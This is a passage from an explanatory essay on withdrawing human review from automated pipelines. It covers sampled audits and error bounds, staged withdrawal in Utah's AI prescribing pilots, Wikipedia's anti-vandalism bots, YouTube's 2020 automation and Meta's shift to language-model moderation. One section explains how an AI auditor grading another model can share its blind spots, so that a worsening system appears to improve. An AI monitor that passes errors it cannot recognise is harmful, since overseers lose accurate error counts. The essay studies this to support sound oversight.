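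Huq's argument is stronger against requiring a person to make every decision than against letting someone who was significantly affected ask for human review afterwards. Someone who asks for review gives the reviewer new information and a reason to pay attention, which a reviewer reading the five-hundredth item in a queue lacks. Review on request also costs much less. Reviewing every item in the million-item pipeline at 30 cents each would cost $300,000 a day. If one person in a thousand asked for a hearing that cost $20, the hearings would cost $20,000 a day.

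A right to appeal does little good if the person hearing the appeal can't depart from the score. A loan officer who doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score, and whose manager expects an explanation for every exception, will usually uphold the original decision.

### Measuring reliance

An operator can start by listing everyone who receives the output, as well as any programs that do, because another team's software may read a database field every night that no person ever opens. Access logs can show this more reliably than a survey of colleagues. If the operator also passed along the score, its date and whether anyone reviewed it with the label, the most important caveats would not be lost at the first step.

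Recipients also need to be able to check the output without too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Across five studies with 731 participants, people's reliance on wrong suggestions depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. Explanations helped when they made checking easier than solving the maze unaided. This suggests that people often accept a wrong output because they judge that checking it isn't worth the effort. An operator can reduce that effort by, for example, showing the relevant sentence of a policy next to the chatbot's answer.

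People may not check an output even when checking is easy. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page, and one click would have revealed the contradiction, but Moffatt had no reason to suspect one. The airline could have counted how many customers opened the page before they booked. If only 10% did, q for that answer might be as high as 90%. Where errors can do no lasting harm, the operator can also plant a few to test whether recipients catch them, as it would with reviewers, as long as it tells the recipients afterwards.

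Whether a disclaimer lowers q depends on its wording and what it covers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

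Those doubts were part of individual answers. A warning on every output, like Apple's italics, can make people more cautious in general but can't help them tell a wrong summary from a right one. Doubts about individual answers help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and language models are often badly calibrated.

Labelling only some outputs can make people trust the others more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people which news headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers marked some as false, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a mark. People apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked. An operator who attaches "not reviewed" only to the outputs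 it worries about could therefore make people rely more on the others, which nobody reviewed either.

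## Checking a pipeline without reviewing every item

Reviewers who read every item attentively also show the operator how often the system is wrong, so an operator who removes them needs another way to measure its error rate. The usual approach is to run the system alongside the reviewers, compare their decisions, and withdraw the reviewers in stages. After that, people audit random samples and monitor complaints and outcomes, and the operator restores review if errors exceed a limit set beforehand.

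### Running the system beside the reviewers

In shadow running, the system processes real items but its outputs have no effect. The gardening forum could run its filter on every comment for a month while moderators make the decisions. The moderators shouldn't see the filter's results, or they may simply agree with them. When the filter and a moderator disagree, a second moderator decides which was right without knowing which result came from the filter. The second moderator should also read some comments on which they agreed, since both can be wrong.

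A less careful comparison can make the system look better than it is. In January 2026 Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, with doctors checking each renewal at first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the remaining cases the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the request. At least one of the two approved in 97% of all cases. But the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. A second doctor who reread some of the 91% might have objected to a few.

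Both doctors also worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, neither doctor could notice the omission. A stricter comparison would have a doctor interview some of the patients separately.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors read n randomly chosen items and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For samples of more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Bounding the error rate at 1% therefore takes 300 clean items, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 3,000.

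For a large pipeline, the required sample size hardly depends on how many items the pipeline handles. At 30 cents per item, reviewing a sample of 3,000 costs $900, whereas reviewing every item in a pipeline that handles a million a day would cost $300,000 a day.

A single error in the sample raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so the sample would need about 4,700 items to support the same 0.1%. Blaming the error on something unusual and drawing a fresh sample makes a misleading result more likely. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has only a 5% chance of containing no errors, but someone who draws up to ten such samples has a 40% chance of getting one with no errors.

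The rule also counts only the errors that auditors recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report finding none in a trial. If auditors recognise a share c of errors, the bound becomes 3/(c·n). With 3,000 clean items, the bound is 0.2% if auditors recognise half the errors and 2% if they recognise 5%. Operators can estimate c by planting errors in the audit sample, as they would with reviewers.

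### Small groups, rare errors and misses

A pipeline can meet an overall error bound even if one part of it has a much higher error rate. Drug-safety specialists apply the 3/n rule separately to age and gender groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1% of a forum's comments are in Portuguese, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If all 30 are clean, the operator can bound the error rate in Portuguese at only about 10%. Bounding it at 0.1% in each of 20 languages takes 60,000 clean comments. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the operator needs about 120,000. Most operators won't pay to review that many, so they have to accept a looser bound for the smaller languages or keep human review there.

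Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. The earlier example had a million invoices a day, ten of which contained an $18,000 error. A random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including any of the ten. If all ten are among 10,000 unusually large invoices, a sample of 3,000 from that group has a 97% chance of including at least one. This works only if someone has guessed correctly where the expensive errors are, so some of the sample should still come from the other invoices.

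To find false negatives, auditors have to read items that the system left alone. Suppose a filter handles a million comments and hides 10,000, of which 9,000 are spam. Auditors who read only hidden comments can find the 1,000 false positives but no missed spam. If they read a random 3,000 of the 990,000 published comments and find no spam, they can be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of published comments are spam. That is up to 990 comments, so the filter could still be missing a tenth of all spam. Auditors can improve the estimate by reading more of the comments that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They should also sample the lowest-scoring comments, because any spam that the filter rated as clearly harmless will be there.

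### Utah's acne prescriptions

A newer pilot in Utah withdraws doctors in stages from first prescriptions as well as renewals. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatment based on photographs of a patient's face and answers to medical questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the daily reviews end at the 500th patient overall, which would make the second stage 400 patients.

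Withdrawing doctors gradually doesn't make prescribing medicine a low-stakes task, but the pilot's scope limits the harm. The pilot accepts only adults, excludes severe acne, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and restricts the AI to treatment plans approved in advance.

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones:

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if none has an error | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
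|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Even after 500 flawless cases, the AI could still be getting one in every 167 prescriptions wrong. If 40 of those patients had dark skin and the AI made no mistakes with them, its error rate for such patients could still be about 7%. Doctors will probably object to some of the first 100 cases, perhaps three or four, since Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's earlier recommendations. The reviews could show that the true agreement rate is 80%, which would be worth knowing before the system prescribes alone, but they would probably miss a dangerous mistake that happens once in 2,000 cases.

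It also matters who does the reviewing. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's agreement with that Utah office, allows Nolla to give de-identified data to state-vetted outside auditors for statistical validation. The auditors' findings would be better evidence than the company's own agreement rate.

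The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of review for prescription renewals. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone there, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases once doctors stop approving them beforehand. If that is right, doctors would review about 100 patients' renewals in the second stage instead of 1,000, and finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

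The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score that the system has to reach. As written, the system moves to the next stage after a certain number of patients, however well or badly those cases went. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, a form for applicants, goes further by requiring benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a plan for going back a phase if performance gets worse.

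### When to bring the reviewers back

A plan for restoring human review needs an error threshold suited to the sample size. Suppose a company audits 50 outputs a week from a system that is normally wrong 1% of the time, and restores review if it finds three errors in one week. If the error rate rises to 5%, the audit has a 46% chance of triggering the change each week, so detection takes about two weeks on average. Lowering the threshold to two errors raises the chance to 72%, but the company would then recall its reviewers about once every 11 weeks when the error rate hadn't changed. A larger sample improves both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The company also needs reviewers it can recall, so dismissing them all to save wages would make the plan hard to carry out.

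Complaints can reveal a problem sooner than a weekly sample, as long as someone counts them. In Doctronic's pilot, pharmacists see which prescription renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. A sudden rise in these referrals or requests is a good reason to restore human review, even before anyone has worked out the cause.

A low number of complaints doesn't prove that errors are rare. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring, but doctors were still approving every renewal at the time, and patients don't always connect a new symptom with an old prescription. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, and their guidance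 advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. They prefer to apply the 3/n rule to the patients that researchers studied.

### Drift

Audit results describe only the period the sample came from. They can become outdated through drift, which is a change, after approval, in the inputs or in what counts as the right answer for them. For example, a spam filter that worked in March may make more mistakes in June because spammers have reworded their advertisements or the forum has banned links to shops. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model can get worse while processor and memory use look normal.

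Many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with the ones from when the system was approved. This requires no labels, but it detects changes in the inputs rather than errors in the verdicts. A surge of comments about tomatoes in summer may be harmless, while a new rule about shop links makes old verdicts wrong even though the comments stay the same. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI into practice and found that many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production settings. An operator therefore has little evidence that such a tool can replace audits.

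Pooling audits over a long period can hide drift. An operator who reads 250 items a month and finds no errors for a year can bound the year's average error rate at 0.1%, but can bound December's rate only at 1.2% from that month's 250 items alone.

Sometimes the operator changes the system. When Doctronic's AI referred a case to a doctor, the doctor considered the referral overly cautious 31% of the time, and one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the 91% agreement rate would describe a version no longer in use, and the newly approved renewals would be ones the earlier version had referred to a doctor. But Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

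### A guarantee with conditions

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a confidence threshold so that errors stay below a limit. The operator takes n items with known correct answers, which the system hasn't trained on, and chooses a limit α. For each possible threshold, the operator counts k, the number of items that the system would have decided alone and got wrong. Raising the threshold sends more items to people, so k can only fall or stay the same. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which

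(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled items and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the lowest one at which the system makes no more than nine errors on those items. The chance that the system will decide the next item alone and get it wrong is then at most 1%. The method works even with a poor model, though it would have to send more items to people.

The guarantee limits errors as a share of all items, including those that people decide. If the system decides only a tenth of the items alone, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of its own decisions to be wrong. The 1% is also an average over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. This is why 999 clean items are enough for a limit of 0.1% here, whereas the 3/n rule requires about 3,000 for 95% confidence. The limit is an average over items too, so errors in Portuguese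 can be far more common unless the operator labels Portuguese comments and sets a separate threshold for them.

The proof assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does an update to the model or its instructions. Spammers break it deliberately when they learn what gets through. The labels also have to be right, because the method only limits how often the system disagrees with them, including any mistakes made by tired reviewers.

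The operator can restore the guarantee by labelling a new random sample and choosing the threshold again. The guarantee depends on sampled audits to stay valid, so it can't replace them.

### AI as the auditor

Another AI model could do that labelling, and there is no reason to assume that a person would do it better. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises that a language model will review every patient interaction, far more than doctors could read. A model also doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did.

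An AI auditor may share the errors it is meant to count. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model grading clinical text from another GPT model may give high marks to mistakes that neither can recognise. Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a separate class of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and combining the two kinds improved results only slightly. Some of these shared errors may be cases on which the human raters disagreed.

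Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten AI judges, which provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Treating the ten as independent made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons, but those differences disappeared after accounting for the judges' shared errors. An operator relying on such comparisons could easily replace a good filter with a worse one.

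An AI auditor can be useful for finding errors but bad at measuring how often they occur. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and the auditor flags 40% of the errors and 2% of the correct outputs. It will flag about 2.4% of all outputs. If the error rate triples and the auditor still catches 40% of errors, that figure rises only to about 3.1%. If the auditor can't recognise any of the new errors, the figure falls very slightly, so the system appears to have improved even though its error rate has tripled.

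It is sensible to have the AI check every output and people check a small random sample, including outputs the AI passed. People can then estimate what the AI misses, while the AI flags other suspicious cases for them to check. An operator who drops the human sample can still count the AI's objections but won't know what share of the errors it catches.

### Outcomes that make audits unnecessary

Some pipelines collect the right answer without human labeling. A ride-hailing app that predicts when a car will arrive also records the actual arrival time on every completed trip, so paying people to audit the predictions would be a waste. These records are useful because they come quickly, cover nearly every item and don't depend on what anyone thought of the prediction.

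Payment disputes are a partial check on a fraud model. The cardholder knows whether they made the purchase and hasn't seen the model's score, so a dispute is independent evidence that the model wrongly approved a payment. But disputes can arrive weeks later, some victims never notice the charge, and some people dispute purchases they did make. A company could perhaps audit fewer approved payments, but because blocked payments produce no disputes, it would still need another way to find out how many honest customers it turned away.

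Outcomes can also be too ambiguous to replace an audit. If a patient's acne doesn't improve, the AI may have chosen the wrong cream, or the patient may have stopped using it.

### Removing audits and appeals as well

Replacing review of a million items a day with an audit of 3,000 a month saves most of the wages. Ending the audit of such a large pipeline as well would save very little more, and it would remove the means of noticing drift. Removing human review entirely makes sense when even a complete failure would cost less than the checking. Suppose a forum's software suggests a related discussion under each of 10,000 posts a year, and a bad suggestion wastes half a cent's worth of a reader's time. If every suggestion were bad, the loss for the year would be $50. A $900 audit would cost far more than it could save, and a suggested link doesn't need a formal appeals process.

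Small pipelines with more serious errors are harder to check. A forum with 300 comments a month would need ten months to collect 3,000, by which time the spam would have changed. Its owner can't get a tight bound on the error rate and has to rely on mistakes being easy to notice and undo, so a spam folder and a way to email the staff would help more than a statistical audit.

Sampled audits and appeals can't replace each other. If a million items contain 10,000 errors, auditors who read 3,000 items will see about 30 of the errors, and the people affected by the other 9,970 still need a way to appeal. Audits are needed too, because people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour.

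A site that discards blatant spam unseen could check for mistakes, and keep most of the convenience, by saving a random one in a hundred of the discarded comments for a person to read. If it discards 30,000 comments a month and the 300 it saves are all spam, probably no more than about 1% of the discarded comments were genuine. That could still mean losing about 300 genuine comments a month, with no way to recover them.

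## Content moderation without human reviewers

Wikipedia is one of the easiest places to let software moderate alone. Every edit is public, the site keeps earlier versions of each page, and anyone can undo a revert (the removal of someone's edit) in a few seconds. Since 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has reverted vandalism on the English edition within seconds, without human approval.

### How ClueBot NG decides what to revert

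ClueBot NG uses a neural network to give each Wikipedia edit a score between 0 and 1, and it reverts edits that score above a threshold. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* explains that the volunteers behind the bot choose what share of constructive edits it may wrongly revert, and a program calculates the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. The program uses edits that people have classified but the network didn't train on, since a network looks more accurate on examples it has already seen.

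Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot catches about 40% of vandalism when it is limited to wrongly reverting 0.1% of constructive edits. Under an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. Under the earlier limit, the bot would catch 2,750 of them and wrongly revert about 238 good edits. Under the stricter one, it would catch 2,000 and wrongly revert 95. The stricter limit therefore saves about 143 good edits but lets through 750 more acts of vandalism, which makes sense only if a wrongful revert is at least five times as bad as a miss. That seems plausible for Wikipedia, because any reader can remove a rude word, but a newcomer whose first edit is reverted may never make another.

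The bot also leaves some edits alone whatever their score, including those by whitelisted users and by users with many edits and few warnings. It won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day, except on a special list of pages. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one of the developers explains that this lets people restore an edit that the bot wrongly removed. An appeal therefore takes a few seconds and needs nobody's agreement. By contrast, after staff lifted the first block on the newcomer with the long post, Discourse's filter blocked them again.

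People can also report the mistake to the maintainers, who look for its cause, and an administrator can stop ClueBot NG entirely by changing one page to "False". Vandals can exploit the once-a-day rule too, so human editors have to deal with persistent vandals as well as the 60% of vandalism that the bot never catches. Missing that much is acceptable because thousands of people are still watching for vandalism.

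### A threshold that didn't transfer

Only nine language editions of Wikipedia have had a bot of this kind, and volunteers maintain them. Lo and Walton (2024), in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development*, point out that each bot depends on a technically skilled volunteer and may stop working if that person leaves. Their employer, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built a shared tool, Automoderator. Each edition has to request the tool, and its administrators can adjust it or switch it off immediately. Before the launch, editors could use a spreadsheet of past edits to compare their decisions with the tool's.

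In early 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation tested how Automoderator would perform on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary. The test, described in *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, covered 4,508 edits from the last week of January. The team used a threshold of 0.87, which it had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia data would give a 1% error rate.

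At that threshold, Automoderator would have reverted 12.9% of the edits, or about 580. A staff member rounded this down to 500 and still thought it seemed like a lot, because people and bots on the site had together reverted only 509. The existing bot had reverted about 32.

Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, it would also have reverted about 70 edits that nobody else objected to (1.8% of all such edits). If it had caught only half of the 509, it would have wrongly reverted about 8% of the good edits. This assumes that the site's editors overlook few bad edits, as the staff member believed. The team concluded that the threshold probably wasn't accurate for this edition and considered repeating the analysis for each one. The team had run the model only on past edits, so nobody lost any work.

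The right threshold varies widely between languages. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, engineers calculated the score at which a related model would flag 15% of the edits that nobody later reverted. It was 0.26 for Urdu and 0.94 for Malay. A company that tests a filter in English and then uses it everywhere is assuming that the same threshold suits every language.

### Two meanings of an error rate

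A false positive rate of 0.1% means that ClueBot NG reverts one in every 1,000 good edits, but the share of its reverts that are wrong can be much higher. In the invented example, 95 of its 2,095 reverts are wrong, or 4.5%. If only 1% of edits were vandalism, about 20% of its reverts would be wrong, with the same false positive rate and the same share of vandalism caught. The two measures are easy to confuse, and during the 2010 trial one editor discussed the 0.25% limit as though it were a share of the edits the bot catches.

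The foundation's 15% thresholds show how large the gap can get. On German Wikipedia, nobody reverted 82% of the edits above the threshold. On Urdu Wikipedia, where people revert very few edits, the figure was 99%. These rates are acceptable for the engineers' dashboard, which suggests edits for people to look at, but far too high for a bot that reverts edits itself.

The second kind of error rate is how often people undo a bot's reverts. On Simple English Wikipedia, someone other than the original author later undid 6.2% of the existing bot's reverts. That appears to be 2 out of 32, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 21%. For a Romanian bot that uses the same model as Automoderator, the figure was 1.7%. Neither figure is directly comparable with a false positive rate, and both leave out authors who restored their own edits, as ClueBot NG's page tells people to do.

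### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers out of the office, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. It expected more wrongful removals and preferred them to leaving harmful videos up. YouTube's transparency figures for the quarters before and after the change show what happened:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
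| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about a half. Reinstatements also doubled as a share of all removals, from about 0.7% to 1.4%, so the increase wasn't just a result of removing more videos. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal in either quarter, so these figures give only a minimum number of mistakes. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, but the table doesn't show how many of the other 11 million removals were wrong.

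YouTube limited the harm by generally not issuing strikes, the warnings that can lead to a creator losing their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A creator could then lose a video by mistake without moving closer to losing the channel. Because YouTube still had its reviewers, it was able to start giving more of the work back to them by September.

The wider industry kept the automated moderation it introduced in 2020. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked that year for the change to be temporary, but York and McSherry (2026), writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, now consider it a permanent part of how platforms govern speech.

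### Meta's move to language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is attempting a larger change without a pandemic to force it. In March 2026, it said it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once each had consistently outperformed its current methods (Meta, 2026). It also said it would rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supply its moderators. Meta reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

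The change soon proved faster than "the next few years" suggested. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, states that language models had already taken over about half of human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality. It reported that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

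According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI moderation systems often remove legitimate posts and struggle with nuance, especially outside English. One employee had tried to raise problems with particular moderation teams and found a whole team gone. Another said it had become hard to reach anyone who could fix a mistake, even for people who know someone at Meta. Meta replied that people can appeal.

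The employees' account of job cuts has some support. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included staff on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse and disinformation. Evidence of wrongful removals is weaker. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but nobody has shown how many takedowns involved AI, and some of the rise may come from people knowing to report them to the group. Meta attributed most of the Brazilian cases to court orders and electoral rules.

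### How both accounts could be true

A model can make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and still moderate worse outside English. Suppose reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the model gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up nine-tenths of posts and 15% wrong in the rest. The model's average error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate, but people who post in the smaller languages face 50% more mistakes than before.

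The number of mistakes could also rise while the error rate falls. If a model is cheap enough to check twice as many posts as people did, an error rate of 8.7% produces 74% more mistakes than the reviewers' 10%. This fits one employee's concern that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale. But many of the extra checks would find real violations, so the larger total alone wouldn't show that the change was a bad idea.

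Moderation accuracy has differed greatly between languages in the past. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, cite internal Meta documents showing that its algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic content on the site. The documents are several years old and describe earlier algorithms, so they can't show how the new models perform, but they are a good reason not to accept a worldwide average.

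Meta could settle most of this dispute by publishing a better test. For each language and type of violation, it would randomly sample posts that its systems removed and posts they left up. People fluent in the language would classify the posts without knowing what the systems had decided, and reviewers of the kind Meta is replacing would judge the same posts under their usual time limits. Meta would publish the false positive and false negative rates for both the systems and the reviewers, with the sample sizes. It would also publish how many people appealed, how long they waited, how many got a decision from a person, and how many won.

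The test would need to cover the model that Meta uses. The Financial Times reported that staff had been using Google's Gemini and were recently told to switch to Meta's own Muse Spark, so earlier results may not apply. Meta trains its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that these include decisions on appeals. If those reviewers misunderstood a dialect, the model may have learned the same misunderstanding. A test that treated their decisions as correct would then miss it.

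### From hidden spam to a police report

Even a fair test would leave open which actions the software should take alone, since the same mistaken classification can have very different effects.

| Action | What a mistake does | What the platform can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a spam comment | Readers miss a comment | The comment |
| Removing a post | The author loses an audience, perhaps on the one day the post mattered | The post, but not the missed audience |
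| Closing an account | The person loses contacts, photos and possibly income | The account, if the platform kept the data |
| Reporting someone to the police | The person may face an investigation | Very little, once the police have acted |

Hiding spam passes most of the tests for removing human review if the platform keeps what it hides. Removing ordinary posts can pass too, but a campaign post loses most of its value if the platform doesn't restore it until the week after the election. A platform could set a higher threshold for removing political posts during a campaign, or have people check them first.

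Closing an account is worse than removing one post, partly because it may take away the user's means of complaining. Meta has announced that people will keep playing a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts, but these appeals happen after the closure. A person who depends on the account for a business could lose weeks of sales before winning the appeal, so the platform should have someone review the closure of a long-established account beforehand, unless leaving it open would be dangerous.

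Reports to the police need human review before they go out, both because an innocent person could come under suspicion and because skipping review can delay an investigation. According to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*, US investigators can't open an AI-generated report without a search warrant unless someone at the company has looked at the content. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, so human review can save time even if the software is always right.

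Investigators are already receiving more reports than they can use. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* describes testimony that the number of tips one New Mexico department received from Meta doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many lacked the necessary images or text, or didn't describe a crime. Officers suspect that Meta's AI flags too much so that the company can avoid penalties under a 2024 law that expanded what platforms must report. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Meta's head of child safety policy, speaking in court, blamed federal law for the excess. Both explanations may be right, since a company that faces a penalty for missing a case and none for a useless report will send a lot of useless reports. Investigators then have to sort through the false positives, and the company has little reason to raise its threshold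 for reporting.

A platform can use different levels of review for different moderation actions. Software could hide a suspected child abuse image immediately to protect the child and other users, and a trained person could check the image before the company reports the uploader.

### Why EU law requires people for complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act similarly distinguishes between the first decision and later complaints. Platforms may remove posts automatically if they tell the author why and disclose that they used automated means. Users then have at least six months to complain. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Small companies are generally exempt, so the gardening forum wouldn't have to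 hire anyone.

Even where software makes millions of removals alone, people should handle the appeals, which are far fewer and more likely to involve a mistake. On YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, appeals amounted to about one thirty-fifth of removals, and half of them succeeded. A person who reads appeals will therefore find far more mistakes per hour than one who reads removals at random. The user who posted can also supply context that the first decision lacked, such as that a slur was quoted. And if the model that removed the post also decided the appeal, it might repeat its mistake.

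Meta's announcement mentions human involvement in appeals against disabled accounts, but the EU also requires it for complaints about a single post. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) examines the human rights standards behind such requirements.

Like other requirements for human involvement, the rule doesn't specify how carefully anyone must check, so a platform that wants to know whether its complaints staff catch mistakes would have to deliberately insert some into the cases they review.

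The Act also requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, and indicators of their automated systems' accuracy. The largest platforms have to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. These figures are close to what is needed to test the claims about Meta, but they will be more informative about Romanian than about Arabic or Swahili, which aren't official EU languages. The reversal figures are harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that staff defer to it.

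### How far EFF would go

EFF's July 2026 position is stricter than EU law. York and McSherry recommend that automated tools "help, not replace, human moderators" and that human moderators promptly decide appeals. They also recommend that companies regularly audit the tools for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and they ask lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

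The recommendation on appeals is easier to defend than the one against replacing moderators. Taken literally, the recommendation against replacing moderators would rule out ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism without a moderator and lets people restore their work. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that allow automated removals with or without human review if the company has "sufficiently high confidence" in their accuracy. That test is better than a general preference for people, but it needs a numerical accuracy threshold for each language and each action.

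The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was collecting comments on language models in October 2026. CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which mainly addresses hateful posts that moderation misses. One example is a video celebrating the Holocaust that uses a juice box emoji for Jews because the words sound alike. The person who posted it won't complain that it is still up, so the platform depends on reports from other users and on auditors who understand the coded reference. CyberWell accepts that language models could give moderators more time for such cases, but that benefit depends on the company keeping its moderators.

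### Harm to moderators

Human review can also harm the reviewers. Moderators watch killings, torture and child abuse. In a lawsuit in Kenya, a doctor assessed 144 former Facebook moderators, some of whom had earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder in about four-fifths of the group. They had volunteered for the assessment and were suing the company, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators in general. But it is strong evidence that the work can do serious and lasting damage.

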